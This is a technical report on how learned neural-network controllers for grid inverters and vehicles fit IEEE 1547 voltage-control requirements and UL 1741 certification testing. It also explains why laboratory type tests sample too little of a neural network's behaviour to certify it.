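# Safety certification of learned controllers in power systems and vehicles

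## Learned controllers and how safety approval works

A controller is a device or program that keeps a physical system near a wanted state, such as a room at 20 °C, a grid voltage close to its rated value, or a car at a safe distance from the one in front. For most controllers in service, an engineer wrote the rule that turns measurements into actions. A learned controller gets its rule from training, on recorded data or in simulation, and usually stores it in a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called weights. Before such a controller may act on a power grid or in a road vehicle, someone has to show that the product containing it meets safety requirements, in a form that a testing laboratory, a utility or a public authority will accept. The procedures for this work, called safety certification, are decades old in both industries and were developed for rules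 that a person can read and check.

### From measurement to action

A feedback controller works in a loop. A sensor measures the system, the controller computes a response, an actuator carries it out, and the sensor then measures the result. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026) describes such loops in the heating of a large building, where a sensor reads the air temperature, the controller compares it with the setpoint, and a valve adjusts the flow of hot water through the heating coil. The most common control rule in industry is proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control. It adds up the present error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change, each multiplied by a fixed number called a gain.

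In *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) write a feedback controller as u = π(x, r). The policy π maps the system's state x and a reference r, such as the desired voltage, to an action u. In a learned controller, the policy has adjustable weights, and training searches for the weights that score best on a numerical objective.

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error, usually in a simulator. The controller tries an action, the simulator returns the next state and a reward, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to raise the expected value of R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …, where each R is the reward at one step and γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Imitation learning can work without a reward. In its simplest form, it fits the network to recorded pairs of situations and expert actions. The expert may be a human driver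 or a slower, more elaborate controller.

In both cases, nobody writes down what the controller should do in each situation. An engineer can read the three gains of a PID loop and work out its response to a given error, but can learn very little from a network's weights without running the network or analysing it mathematically. The reward does not replace a rule, because it ranks outcomes without forbidding any of them. A controller can therefore earn a high total reward and still occasionally break a limit. For model-free reinforcement learning, which builds no model of the system, Schoellig and colleagues list the guarantees as "none intrinsic".

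Performance on a real system also depends strongly on the coverage and quality of the training data. A braking network trained mostly on dry roads has learned little about braking on ice. Engineers can vary the simulator's settings during training, a technique called domain randomisation, so that the controller trains on a wider range of conditions. This partly compensates for the mismatch between training and use, but it reduces performance by an amount that is hard to predict.

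Retraining a learned controller changes its behaviour again. It adjusts many of the network's weights together, and the network may lose something it had learned earlier. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. By contrast, an engineer who corrects part of a written rule can usually see that the rest is unchanged.

### An inverter that regulates voltage and a car that drives

An inverter is a power-electronic device that connects solar panels, batteries or vehicles to the alternating-current grid. On a street with many solar roofs, local voltage can rise at midday and sag in the evening when people charge their cars. Distribution networks commonly have to keep voltage within 5% of its rated value, or between 104.5 and 115.5 volts for a 110-volt supply. An inverter can help by supplying or absorbing reactive power, the part of the alternating-current flow that does no net work but shifts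 the voltage. The conventional rule is a volt-var curve, defined by a few points, which sets how much reactive power the inverter supplies or absorbs at each voltage.

In *Decentralized Safe Reinforcement Learning for Voltage Control*, Cui, Li and Zhang (2021) replace the conventional linear rule at each connection point with a small neural network. At each step, the network takes the local voltage as input and outputs a correction to the inverter's reactive power. Each network trains on its own record of voltages and costs, without real-time communication with its neighbours. They design the networks so that the correction always grows with the voltage deviation, but never faster than a limit calculated from the electrical data of the feeder (the local line and its branches). They prove that, under this restriction, voltages in a simplified linear model of the feeder return to their reference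 after a small disturbance.

Some controllers keep learning after installation. *Decentralized Gain Learning for Voltage Control via Local Trajectory Convolution* (Dong and Cui, 2026) describes a method in which each inverter sets its next reactive power to the present value minus a gain k times the voltage deviation. The inverter holds k fixed for a round of measurements, then uses its own voltage record to calculate which way to move k, within fixed upper and lower bounds, to reduce an objective function for the whole network. In simulation, the gains followed changing conditions as intended. Such an inverter is awkward for a laboratory to test, because the laboratory would test it with the gain it had that day, and only the bounds and the update method would stay the same in service.

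A car that learns to brake or drive is the harder case. In a modest version, a trained network judges from camera and radar signals whether something is in the car's path, and a conventional program applies the brakes. In the most ambitious version, one network turns camera images directly into steering, acceleration and braking. Learned control of this general kind has moved beyond simulation. Schoellig and colleagues list autonomous driving and racing among its applications, and mention that networks trained to copy a slower optimising controller have run on production-grade automotive control units.

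The inverter measures one voltage, which should stay within a set range, but the car receives images, and no formula defines "no pedestrian ahead" in terms of pixels. Participants at a US National Science Foundation workshop, reported in *Science of Safe AI* (2025), defined safety in ways that ranged from never exceeding the speed limit, which a program can check, to "bad things do not happen", which it cannot. They also pointed out that a decision-making fault shared by a whole fleet does more harm than one bad driver. The same concern applies to inverters, since thousands of them may run identical software on the same regional grid.

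A single learned controller can involve both power systems and vehicles. In *Reinforcement Learning for Vehicle-to-Grid Voltage Regulation*, Wang, Jacob and colleagues (2026) trained a controller that uses parked electric vehicles to support grid voltage while keeping enough charge in their batteries.

Researchers have also trained controllers for other equipment. In a microgrid, a small network that can disconnect from the main grid and supply its own buildings, a learned controller can divide the load between generators and batteries. In a building's energy system, it can tune a PID loop, replace the loop, or choose setpoints for conventional loops, which still control the valves by a written rule. It can also set the charging current for a battery, or the fuel and ignition timing for an engine.

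### Standards, laws, certificates and approvals

People often say that a product "is certified" when they mean any of four different things.

A standard is a document of rules or characteristics for repeated use that a recognised body has approved by consensus. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, takes this definition from the international standards organisations. Publishing a standard does not by itself make it binding. The US government's *Trade Guide* to the world trade rules on product requirements distinguishes standards, which are voluntary, from technical regulations, which governments impose and which are mandatory.

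A standard acquires legal force when a law or a regulator's rule refers to it. One example is IEEE 1547, the American standard for connecting solar panels, batteries and other small resources to the grid. *Current Status of Equipment and Practices*, from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a power industry research body, explains that the requirements of the 2018 edition take effect only once the responsible authority adopts them. That authority may be a state utility commission, a municipality or the board of a cooperative. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Revised IEEE 1547 Standard Will Aid Solar Integration*, states choose whether to adopt the standard, and the authorities in charge of interconnection then decide whether and how to use its functions. The standard is also mentioned in a federal law, the Energy Policy Act of 2005, according to Energy-Storage.news'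 *Raising standards for interconnecting renewables across the US*. Whether an inverter is legally required to meet the standard can therefore depend on the state.

How well a standard suits learned controllers depends on the kind of requirements it contains. In Carnahan and Phelps's example of a water pipe, a performance standard sets the pressure the pipe must withstand and lets the manufacturer choose the material, while a design standard prescribes copper of a given gauge and diameter. A limit on how fast an inverter must respond to a voltage change is a performance requirement, and a neural network may meet it as well as any other controller. Requirements on how engineers specify, write and review software are much harder to apply to a learned controller, because no one wrote the rule it follows.

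A certificate of conformity states that a product meets specified requirements. It usually rests on tests, but a test report alone does not state that the product conforms. The most common test is the type test, done in a laboratory on a sample that represents every unit of the same design. A statement of conformity from the manufacturer is called a supplier's declaration, and only one from an independent organisation is certification in the strict sense. Carnahan and Phelps write that declarations are generally used where a faulty product would do little harm, or where penalties and means of removing it from the market are adequate. Vehicle law uses these terms differently. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018), the manufacturer issues the "certificate of conformity" to confirm that a vehicle already built matches an approved type.

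In type approval, a public authority decides before sale whether a type of vehicle, system or component meets the rules, using tests by a laboratory it has designated. The United States instead requires car manufacturers to certify their own vehicles. The manufacturer declares that the vehicle complies with all applicable federal safety standards, and must use "reasonable care" in doing so. The federal road-safety agency certifies no vehicles, according to NHTSA's *New Manufacturers Handbook* (2026), but it enforces the standards and can seek civil penalties of up to $27,168 for each violation. A learned braking system therefore needs an authority's approval before the first sale in Europe, while in the United States the manufacturer judges whether it complies and is held responsible for that judgement later. For an inverter, the closest equivalent to approval is the utility's permission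 to connect.

### Proofs about models, evidence about products

A certificate or approval applies to a particular product, with specific hardware and a specific software version. For safety functions, the assessor also examines how the manufacturer developed the product. The amount of evidence required depends on the integrity level, the grade of rigour that a safety function needs. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, uses SIL 1 to 4, and ISO 26262, its counterpart for road vehicles, uses ASIL A to D. The evidence has to cover the operating domain, the stated conditions under which the controller should work, such as motorways in daylight or a given range of grid voltages. Manufacturers of complex systems may present this evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe in that domain.

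Some research on learned control offers a formal guarantee, a mathematical proof that a stated property holds in every case covered by stated assumptions. Cui and colleagues, for example, proved stability, an advance on earlier work, most of which, they wrote, neglected stability or checked it only in simulation. Their proof applies to an equation that models the feeder, v = Rp + Xq + 1, where v is the voltage at each point as a fraction of its rated value, p and q are the active and reactive power at each point, and R and X represent the feeder's electrical properties. They assume that X is known, for instance from smart-meter data. If the utility rearranges the feeder, X changes, and the safe limit on each controller may change with it. An assessor would have to ask who checks for such changes, and how often.

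Other studies report performance in simulation. Wang and colleagues compared their vehicle-to-grid controller with a standard rule-based one on a simulated 34-node test network. Their controller performed about as well under normal conditions, and its voltage recovery under heavy overload was within 10% of the rule-based controller's. These results are encouraging for the method, but a utility can learn little from them about any particular charger it might be asked to connect.

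Hardware experiments come closer to a type test. In *Model-Free DRL Control for Power Inverters* (2026), researchers compressed a trained controller into a smaller network so that it could run fast enough, then used it to control a real three-phase inverter on a laboratory bench through a series of load changes. But the inverter was a prototype, and the researchers chose the load changes themselves, whereas a type test puts a sample of the product for sale through the tests listed in the standard.

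More research of the same kind would not close this gap by itself. According to *Science of Safe AI*, testing and simulation give no formal guarantee and lack good measures of coverage, while formal verification gives guarantees but works poorly on large systems. The workshop's participants concluded that controllers that combine learned perception with control need new forms of certification. Much of the published work is also hard for outsiders to check. Schoellig and colleagues found that 38 of the 182 papers in a ten-year series of conference sessions on learning-based control had released their code. An assessor would want the code, the training data, the version installed in the product, and a record of who reviewed each change.

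## What IEEE 1547 requires of a grid-connected controller

IEEE 1547 applies to energy resources of any size that connect to a distribution network, the lower-voltage part of the grid that serves homes and businesses. The 2018 edition sets requirements for how this equipment behaves where it connects to the grid. Narang, who chaired the working group for that edition, and Ingram write in *Highlights of IEEE Standard 1547-2018* (2019) that the standard "specifies performance, not design". This allows a neural network in principle, but for voltage control the standard fixes behaviour at the connection point so closely that it leaves little for a learned controller to determine.

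The connection point is normally the utility meter. For simpler installations, it can be the inverter's terminals, according to *Clause-by-Clause Summary of Requirements in IEEE Standard 1547-2018* (Narang, Ingram and colleagues, 2020).

The first edition of IEEE 1547, from 2003, prohibited small generators from regulating voltage and allowed them to disconnect at any disturbance. A 2014 amendment made voltage regulation optional. The 2018 edition requires all of them to be able to regulate voltage and to ride through specified disturbances. The National Rural Electric Cooperative Association's *Guide to the IEEE 1547-2018 Standard and Its Impacts on Cooperatives* (2019) attributes the change to the growing number of these generators. In 2003 they supplied a tiny fraction of capacity and their effects were local, but by 2018 their behaviour during a fault could affect the stability of the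 whole system.

The standard requires equipment to have certain capabilities, and the utility decides which to switch on. The standard also sorts equipment into performance categories. Category A or B describes how much a unit can help regulate voltage in normal conditions, and Category I, II or III describes how severe a disturbance it must ride through. The utility or its regulator chooses which categories apply. NREL recommends Category B for inverters, since nearly all of them can meet it at little or no extra cost. Category III follows the rules of California and Hawaii, which have a lot of rooftop solar.

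### Reactive power and the volt-var curve

A Category B inverter must offer four modes for controlling reactive power. It can hold a constant power factor (a fixed relation between active and reactive power), hold reactive power constant, follow a volt-var curve, or adjust reactive power according to its own active power. It runs one of these modes at a time, according to a presentation by GridLab, a non-profit that advises on grid policy. It must also have a volt-watt mode, which limits active power when voltage is very high and can run alongside the others.

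The factory setting is a power factor of 1, which means no reactive power. An inverter follows the volt-var curve only after the utility enables it. PPL Electric's *Volt/VAR Curve & Ride-Through Settings Guidelines*, for example, make volt-var the default for all inverters on its network.

Engineers usually express voltage as a fraction of its nominal value, so that 1.05 means 5% too high. On the default Category B curve, the inverter exchanges no reactive power between 0.98 and 1.02, a range called the deadband. Outside it, the required amount rises in a straight line until it reaches 44% of the inverter's rating at 0.92 and 1.08, and then stays there. Above 1.02, and up to 1.08, the inverter must absorb

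44% × (v − 1.02) / 0.06,

where v is the measured voltage. At 1.05 this gives 44% × 0.03 / 0.06, or 22%. At 0.95 the inverter must supply the same amount.

| Voltage (fraction of nominal) | On a 120-volt supply | Required reactive power | Active power still available from a 10 kVA inverter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.92 or lower | 110.4 V or lower | supply 44% | 9.0 kW |
| 0.95 | 114 V | supply 22% | 9.8 kW |
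| 0.98 to 1.02 | 117.6 to 122.4 V | none | 10 kW |
| 1.05 | 126 V | absorb 22% | 9.8 kW |
| 1.08 or higher | 129.6 V or higher | absorb 44% | 9.0 kW |

The last column follows from a rule called reactive power priority. The sum of the squares of an inverter's active and reactive power cannot exceed the square of its rating. If a 10 kVA inverter in full sun must absorb 4.4 kvar, only √(10² − 4.4²), or about 9.0 kW, remains for active power. *An Overview of Issues Related to IEEE Std 1547-2018 Requirements Regarding Voltage* (Narang, Mahmud and colleagues, 2021) explains that the inverter must cut active power to stay on the curve, and adds that detailed NREL studies found the energy loss to be minimal for most installations. A learned controller whose reward includes the owner's income would still have an incentive to leave the curve whenever this cut is required.

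The standard also governs how fast the inverter moves along the curve. *Mapping to IEEE Std 1547-2018*, a guide to one of the standard's communication protocols, defines the open-loop response time as the time the inverter takes to reach 90% of its new reactive-power target after a change in voltage. The utility can set this time as low as one second. If the voltage jumps from 1.00 to 1.05, an inverter with that setting must absorb reactive power equal to 19.8% of its rating one second later.

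### Staying connected, tripping and reconnecting

A short circuit on a transmission line can pull down the voltage over a very large area for a moment. If thousands of small generators disconnect in response, the grid loses their power just when it is already in trouble. The 2018 edition therefore contains two sets of limits. Ride-through requirements set how long an inverter must stay connected, and trip requirements set when it must disconnect. NRECA lists these default trip settings for Category III:

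| Condition | Default time within which the inverter must trip |
|---|---|
| Voltage above 1.20 | 0.16 s |
| Voltage above 1.10 | 13 s |
| Voltage below 0.88 | 21 s |
| Voltage below 0.50 | 2 s |
| Frequency above 62.0 Hz | 0.16 s |
| Frequency above 61.2 Hz | 300 s |
| Frequency below 58.5 Hz | 300 s |
| Frequency below 56.5 Hz | 0.16 s |

Between 0.88 and 1.10 times nominal voltage, the inverter must keep running indefinitely without tripping on voltage. A presentation by the generator manufacturer Cat Electric Power gives the ride-through times on either side of that range. Between 0.70 and 0.88, a Category III inverter must keep operating for at least 20 seconds and, with the default settings, trip by 21 seconds. Between 1.10 and 1.20, it must enter momentary cessation, meaning that it stops feeding power within 0.083 seconds but stays ready to resume for at least 12 seconds.

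Category III inverters must also ride through frequency changes of up to 3 Hz per second and sudden shifts in the timing of the voltage wave. They must lower their output when frequency rises and, if they can, raise it when frequency falls. This function, called frequency droop, is always active, though the utility may adjust it.

Utilities can adjust trip settings within permitted ranges, so the settings vary by region. Massachusetts requires inverters to trip after 2 seconds with voltage below 0.88 per unit, whereas the Category II default is 10 seconds below 0.70 per unit. A controller trained on one region's settings may break the rules in another unless it receives the local settings as inputs or a separate function enforces them.

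Islanding requires the opposite response to ride-through. When a section of the network loses its link to the rest of the grid, local generators may keep feeding it, which endangers line workers and equipment. The inverter must detect an unintended island, stop feeding it and trip within 2 seconds, though the utility and the operator can agree to extend this to up to 5 seconds. According to NRECA, the standard does not specify a detection method, so a trained detector is permissible. It would have to distinguish a true island from a distant fault using only measurements at the inverter, and mistaking either for the other would breach a requirement.

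After a trip, the inverter may return to service only when voltage and frequency are within set ranges and a setting called "permit service" is enabled. Limits on each step in active power then prevent it from returning at full output. The 2003 edition imposed a delay of up to five minutes after any stop. The 2018 edition allows, and sometimes requires, a much quicker return after a brief interruption, and uses "trip" for cases in which the inverter may not return quickly.

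Several requirements can apply at once, so the standard also ranks them. A required trip overrides ride-through, and ride-through overrides the normal voltage-control modes. This ranking is a good reason to keep the trip functions in separate conventional code that a learned controller cannot override.

### What the communication interface carries

Every unit except emergency and standby generators needs a local communication interface that supports at least one of three protocols: IEEE 2030.5, IEEE 1815 (also called DNP3) or SunSpec Modbus. A utility can use the interface to read the unit's ratings and present measurements, and to read or change its settings. The unit must answer a read request within 30 seconds. The utility decides whether to use the interface. IEEE 1547 acknowledges that cybersecurity is critically important but leaves it outside the standard's scope.

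For volt-var mode, *Mapping to IEEE Std 1547-2018* lists settings for the reference voltage, the points of the curve, the response time, and an option that lets the inverter slowly adjust its own reference voltage. A utility can use these settings to send a new curve, but not the weights of a neural network.

### Why a freely learned voltage policy breaches the standard

In volt-var mode, the inverter's reactive power must lie on the specified curve. The volt-watt requirement is looser because active power may lie on or below the curve, as Narang and colleagues note in their overview of the voltage rules.

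Suppose a learned policy measures 1.05 per unit at its inverter's terminals, where the default curve requires the inverter to absorb reactive power equal to 22% of its rating. The policy learned in training that houses further along the feeder are at 1.07 on sunny afternoons, so it absorbs 30% instead. This improves voltages on the street but violates the standard, because the requirement applies to each inverter's response to its own voltage. Absorbing 10% at 1.01, where the default curve requires no absorption, would also be a violation.

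The learned controllers of Cui and colleagues, and those of Dong and Cui, depart from the volt-var curve in another way. They use the voltage to calculate a change in reactive power, so the output depends on past voltages as well as the present one. An inverter that has spent several minutes at a voltage of 1.05 could be absorbing far more reactive power than one that has just reached it, whereas on a volt-var curve both would settle at 22%. Gupta, Kekatos and Chatzivasileiadis (2022), in *Optimal Design of Volt/VAR Control Rules of Inverters using Deep Learning*, raise the same objection of non-compliance with IEEE 1547 to another proposal, in which a small neural network at each inverter sets reactive power from local data.

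The one exception is that the utility and the equipment operator may agree on another type of reactive-power control, according to Narang and colleagues' clause-by-clause summary. A pilot project could use a learned policy under such an agreement. But the standard supplies no curve or default settings for such a mode, and the two parties would have to write their own acceptance criteria. Negotiating each case would be impractical for a manufacturer that wants to sell the same inverter to hundreds of utilities.

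### Where learning can enter

Without a special agreement, learning can still be used in three places: choosing the curve settings, sending set-points from a supervisory controller, and controlling the inverter's current in the inner loop.

The standard permits a wide range of settings for the volt-var curve, which Gupta and colleagues list. The reference voltage at the curve's centre can be from 0.95 to 1.05. The deadband can extend up to 0.03 on each side of the reference, or the utility can remove it. The point of maximum reactive power must lie at least 0.02 beyond the edge of the deadband and no more than 0.18 from the reference. The maximum can be any amount up to the inverter's capability. With a reference of 1.00, no deadband and the steepest permitted slope, an inverter would absorb its full 44% at a voltage of 1.02, where the default curve requires none.

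EPRI's *Analysis to Inform CA Grid Integration Rules for PV* (2016), a study with NREL and Sandia National Laboratories, looked for settings that would work everywhere but found that good settings depend strongly on the individual feeder. Methods that used a detailed feeder model generally allowed more solar power, though a generic volt-var curve was among the most effective in its use of reactive power. Narang and colleagues reported simulations of three feeders in which volt-var control increased the amount of solar power one feeder could accept far more than the alternatives did, but a fixed power factor of 0.98 worked better on the other two.

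Most utilities use one profile for their whole territory. PPL Electric instead calculates curves for individual inverters or groups of inverters from their size, location and voltage history. *Cloud-Based Interoperability in Residential Energy Systems* (2025) describes a system that generates curves in the cloud for clusters of inverters and sends them out as grid conditions change. A trained model could calculate the curves in either case, and the inverter would still follow an ordinary curve.

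A supervisory controller, which might run in a utility control room or at a site with many chargers, sends each inverter a reactive power set-point or a limit on active power. The inverter then runs in constant reactive power mode and keeps its own trip and ride-through functions. Some commercial inverters accept only such set-points, not a curve, a complication that *Cloud-Based Interoperability in Residential Energy Systems* also mentions. The vehicle-to-grid controller of Wang and colleagues could work as a supervisory controller.

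IEEE 1547 does little to ensure that the supervisor makes good decisions. Its communication requirements cover only the inverter's local interface, not the network and software beyond it. A certified inverter will carry out a bad set-point as long as it is within the inverter's capability, and a faulty supervisor can send the same one to every inverter it controls. A utility that allows learned supervision therefore needs other safeguards, such as fixed limits on the commands and a safe default when communication fails.

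The inner current control switches the inverter's transistors thousands of times a second to produce the wanted current. A learned controller could replace the conventional one without changing the volt-var curve. The bench experiment in *Model-Free DRL Control for Power Inverters* is a step toward this. IEEE 1547's focus on performance helps most here, because the standard does not prescribe how an inverter shapes its current.

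But the inverter's external behaviour must still stay within every limit in the standard, including the power-quality limits on harmonic currents (distortions at multiples of the grid frequency), direct current, flicker and overvoltage. For example, an inverter may not push the voltage above 138% of nominal for longer than one cycle, about 17 milliseconds in the United States. The inner control also largely determines whether the inverter survives a sudden voltage dip. Of the three places, this one puts the network closest to the hardware and gives other functions the least time to correct it. The tests in IEEE 1547.1 and certification under UL 1741 then establish whether the inverter meets the limits.

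### A neural network that chooses volt-var curves

Gupta and colleagues trained a neural network to find good volt-var curves for a whole feeder. They designed the network so that its weights are the curve settings.

A volt-var curve is made of straight segments that meet at four corners. Four simple units, which each return their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, can reproduce the curve exactly. In each layer of the network, every inverter has a block of these units that calculates its reactive power from the voltage at its connection. A linear feeder model like the one Cui and colleagues used, v = Xq + ṽ, then gives the new voltages. Here q covers only the inverters' reactive power, and ṽ is the voltage that each point would have without it. The next layer repeats the calculation with the new voltages, so each layer represents one time step. On a standard 37-bus test feeder, about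 20 layers bring the voltages within 0.0001 of their final values.

Each inverter has four trainable numbers, which set the centre of its curve, the width of the deadband, the slope and the point of maximum reactive power. All layers share them. During training, the network receives many scenarios of load and sunshine, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers to bring the final voltages closer to 1. After each adjustment, the algorithm moves them to the nearest values that satisfy both the IEEE 1547 ranges and a limit on steepness that prevents voltage oscillations, so the resulting curves always comply with the standard's ranges.

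They tested the method in simulation, with load data from 444 homes and output from 43 solar panels on one day in April 2011. They measured the squared deviation of voltages from nominal, averaged over 80 scenarios, on a three-phase 13-bus feeder with nine controllable inverters. For the period starting at 1 pm, the default curves reduced this deviation by 8% and the trained curves by 54%. For the periods starting at 3, 4 and 5 pm, the default curves made no difference, while the trained curves reduced the deviation by 25% to 35%. The default curves had little effect because the voltages often lay inside their deadband.

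On the 37-bus feeder with ten inverters, training took 40 seconds. A conventional optimiser had not finished after 300 seconds, and its best settings by then left a deviation about 40% larger.

These numbers come from one day of data, and the curves are tuned to the conditions they were trained on. Curves designed for 1 to 2 pm did somewhat worse between 2 and 3 pm than curves designed for the later hour. The linear feeder model's voltages differed from those of a full power-flow calculation by less than 0.1%, but both calculations assume that the utility has accurate data on its feeder. The objective is an average, so a good score does not guarantee that every house stays within its voltage limits.

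The main advantage for certification is that the trained network never runs in the field. The utility trains it centrally, perhaps every two hours, and sends each inverter a few settings that it already accepts. The inverter needs no new approval, and an engineer can plot the proposed curve and reject it. However, each inverter still responds only to its own voltage, and only along a curve of the prescribed shape.

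*Improved Voltage Regulation with Optimal Design of Decentralized Volt-VAr Control* (2025) relies on stronger assumptions. It treats curves without a deadband, which the standard permits, but also assumes that no inverter reaches its reactive-power limit. The paper acknowledges that this may not hold on many current grids. A Category B inverter may reach its limit at 44% of its rating, and the linear curve assumed in the analysis no longer holds beyond that point.

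### Larger plants and the next edition

IEEE 2800, published in 2022, applies instead of IEEE 1547 to solar farms, wind farms and large batteries that connect directly to the transmission system. It covers the whole plant, including the controller that coordinates the inverters, and sets requirements for reactive power, voltage and frequency ride-through, and behaviour during faults. For example, a plant must stay in operation for at least one second when the voltage is above 1.10 and up to 1.20 times nominal. It must also keep exchanging current with the grid through most voltage dips, whereas a Category III inverter on a distribution network must pause its output during deep dips.

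Two incidents in southern California show why large plants need such rules. The grid lost about 1,200 megawatts of solar power after a fault in August 2016, and about 900 megawatts in October 2017. According to Narang and Ingram, investigators of the 2016 event found that some inverters had measured the frequency wrongly and others had paused their output at low voltage. These controllers were conventional, but many units shared the same flaw, which was discovered only when a real fault occurred.

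IEEE 2800 is voluntary until a grid operator or regulator adopts it, but federal regulation now also covers ride-through for large plants. In July 2025 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates the US transmission system, issued Order No. 909, approving a mandatory reliability standard called PRC-029-1. The standard requires owners of inverter-based plants to ensure that their plants ride through defined voltage and frequency disturbances, though existing plants with documented hardware limits can obtain exemptions. The duty covers operation as well as design, so an owner who installs a learned controller remains answerable for what it does in an actual disturbance, regardless of laboratory results.

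IEEE has also begun a full revision of IEEE 1547, as project P1547. Until the new edition is complete and the responsible authorities adopt it, equipment has to meet the 2018 edition and an amendment that changed the permitted trip settings for Category III. New requirements take years to reach products. After the 2018 edition appeared, Narang and Ingram expected the test procedures in the first half of 2020 and the first compliant inverters in late 2020 or 2021. A clause on learned control in the next edition would probably take about as long to reach inverters on sale.

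## How inverters and their software are tested and listed

IEEE 1547 sets the requirements for an inverter, and IEEE 1547.1 sets the tests that check them. The current edition of IEEE 1547.1, which IEEE approved in March 2020, covers type, production, commissioning and periodic tests. Inverters are certified under UL 1741, a standard from the American safety organisation UL. Its Supplement SB refers directly to the procedures in IEEE 1547.1. The rest of UL 1741 deals with hazards such as electric shock and overheating, which matter whatever kind of controller the inverter has.

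The certificate must come from a nationally recognised testing laboratory, which is a laboratory accepted by OSHA, the US workplace-safety agency. EPRI's *DER Interconnection Standards and Certifications in North America* (2023) gives UL, CSA and TÜV as examples. An older part of UL 1741, Supplement SA, lets a laboratory test an inverter against the rules of a single state, such as California. Supplement SB covers the full range of settings that IEEE 1547 requires.

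These procedures were hard to apply even to conventional inverters. EPRI reports, in answers to utilities' questions, that a UL task group needed a 27-page proposal to resolve 111 problems with them. UL then rewrote the whole supplement for the third edition of UL 1741 in September 2021, according to Intertek's *Standards Update Notice* (2023).

Louie, Kelley and colleagues (2026) report in *A Review of Distributed Wind Interconnection Technology and Standards* that certification for small wind turbines can take months and may cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. No wind converter had a Supplement SB certificate when they published in January 2026. Solar inverters are easier to certify, partly because the test equipment suits them better.

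### A volt-var test, step by step

The laboratory connects a sample inverter's input to a programmable direct-current source, which imitates solar panels. It connects the output to a grid simulator, a power supply that can produce whatever voltage and frequency the test needs. Instruments record voltage, current, frequency and harmonics, and software usually runs the test sequence.

For a volt-var test, the engineer loads a curve and a response time into the inverter, lets it settle at nominal voltage, and then changes the voltage in a single step. *Preliminary Gap Analysis of Existing IEEE 1547 and IEEE 2800 Standards* (Ramasubramanian, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes the reactive power at which the inverter settles and the open-loop response time as the two quantities of interest.

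If the voltage steps from 1.00 to 1.08 with the default Category B settings, the inverter should settle at absorbing 44% of its rating. It should reach 90% of that, or 39.6%, within the default response time of five seconds. It passes if both results are within the permitted tolerance. The laboratory repeats the test at other voltages and settings. Supplement SB also includes a volt-var test with unequal voltages on the three phases, and one where the inverter adjusts its own reference voltage.

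Ride-through tests use the same bench. The engineer might lower the voltage to 75% of nominal and check that a Category III inverter keeps running for at least 20 seconds and trips within 21. The test allows for measurement error. QualityLogic's *Automating 1547.1 Compliance* (2026), from a company that sells test software, explains that its program reports a failure only if the inverter trips after the maximum time plus this allowance.

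Real inverters do not respond instantly, even with a fixed curve. *Small Commercial Inverter Laboratory Evaluations of UL 1741 SA* (Gonzalez, Johnson and colleagues, 2016) describes tests of a 24 kW inverter with a steep curve that required full reactive power as soon as the voltage left the range from 0.99 to 1.01. When the voltage rose to 1.05 for three cycles, or a twentieth of a second, the inverter's output did not change. When the surge lasted half a second, the inverter began absorbing reactive power only after the voltage had returned to normal. In a five-second sag to 0.95, it reached full output after about one second. The inverter's response therefore depended on past voltages only through a short measuring delay and a fixed ramp. A few voltage steps were enough to reveal both.

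### From the certificate to the grid

A manufacturer with a certificate can apply to have its inverter added to an approved equipment list. California's list is the most influential, and utilities across the United States use it. For a Supplement SB entry, the California Energy Commission's *Addition of UL 1741 3rd Ed Supplement SB to the Solar* (2022) calls for a document signed or stamped by the laboratory that gives the model numbers and states compliance with both IEEE standards. According to EPRI, 40% of the solar inverters in the list's grid-support category had Supplement SB certificates in November 2023, and the rest had the older kind.

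The factory then runs a shorter set of production tests on every unit, including basic trip checks and a check of the power-control functions. Before the inverter goes into service, the installer loads the utility's settings. EPRI has developed a common file format that lets a utility send its required settings and receive a record of what the installer programmed. A certificate shows that an inverter can follow the utility's curve, but not that the correct curve has been loaded.

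During on-site commissioning tests, technicians inspect the wiring and nameplate, check the settings, and confirm that the inverter stops feeding the grid when it should. The work depends on the installation. NRECA's *Business & Technology Advisory* (2020) describes four types of connection in IEEE 1547.1, ranging from a single unit connected directly to the grid to a system such as a large solar farm with extra control devices. The standard also lists some reasons for retesting equipment later.

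Settings can still change after that, and EPRI advises utilities to assume that owners may alter them, deliberately or by accident. It has developed methods for inferring many of an inverter's settings from smart-meter data, though not its ride-through settings. A utility could use the same data to check whether an inverter with a learned controller still follows a volt-var curve, but not to work out the neural network's weights. A technician on site could do little more than confirm the software version.

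### What the tests sample and what they leave out

A type test checks a limited number of voltages on one unit. This is usually enough for a fixed volt-var curve, because four corners and a response time determine the whole curve. If the inverter responds correctly near each corner and at a point or two between them, only an unusual programming error could make it wrong elsewhere, and a reviewer could look for such an error in the code.

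Certified inverters have programming errors, though mostly in the software around the curve. SunSpec Alliance's *Communication Interface Defects Revealed In UL 1741 SB Certified Inverters* describes defect reports that began to arrive by September 2023. One evaluator found at least one communication interface defect in many of the certified devices it examined. Some used the wrong sign for reactive power, so a command to absorb it could make the inverter inject it instead. In others, the volt-var settings did not work.

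With a neural network, correct results at the tested voltages are weaker evidence about the voltages between them. A network with one input and a single layer of 20 simple units, of the kind that Gupta and colleagues used to reproduce a volt-var curve, can produce a curve with up to 20 corners, while the true curve has four. It could match the true curve at 1.02, 1.05 and 1.08 and still supply reactive power at 1.035, where it should absorb it. Training makes such an error unlikely in conditions the training data covered well, but a handful of test points cannot rule it out.

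If voltage is the only input, a laboratory could test from 0.88 to 1.10 in steps of 0.001. At ten seconds each, the 221 points would take under 40 minutes. This soon becomes impractical with more inputs. The network in *Model-Free DRL Control for Power Inverters* has six inputs, two of which follow from the others when the target voltage is fixed. Testing the other four at 100 levels each would take 100 million measurements, or more than three years at one per second.

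A network's dependence on past inputs is even harder to test. The network may receive the last hour of voltages as input or store information in internal memory. Its response to a voltage of 1.05 per unit might then be correct after a calm morning and wrong after an afternoon of passing clouds. A test that starts from a settled voltage would cover only the calm case. The laboratory would have to choose histories as well as voltages, and IEEE 1547.1 lists no histories that would be representative for a network.

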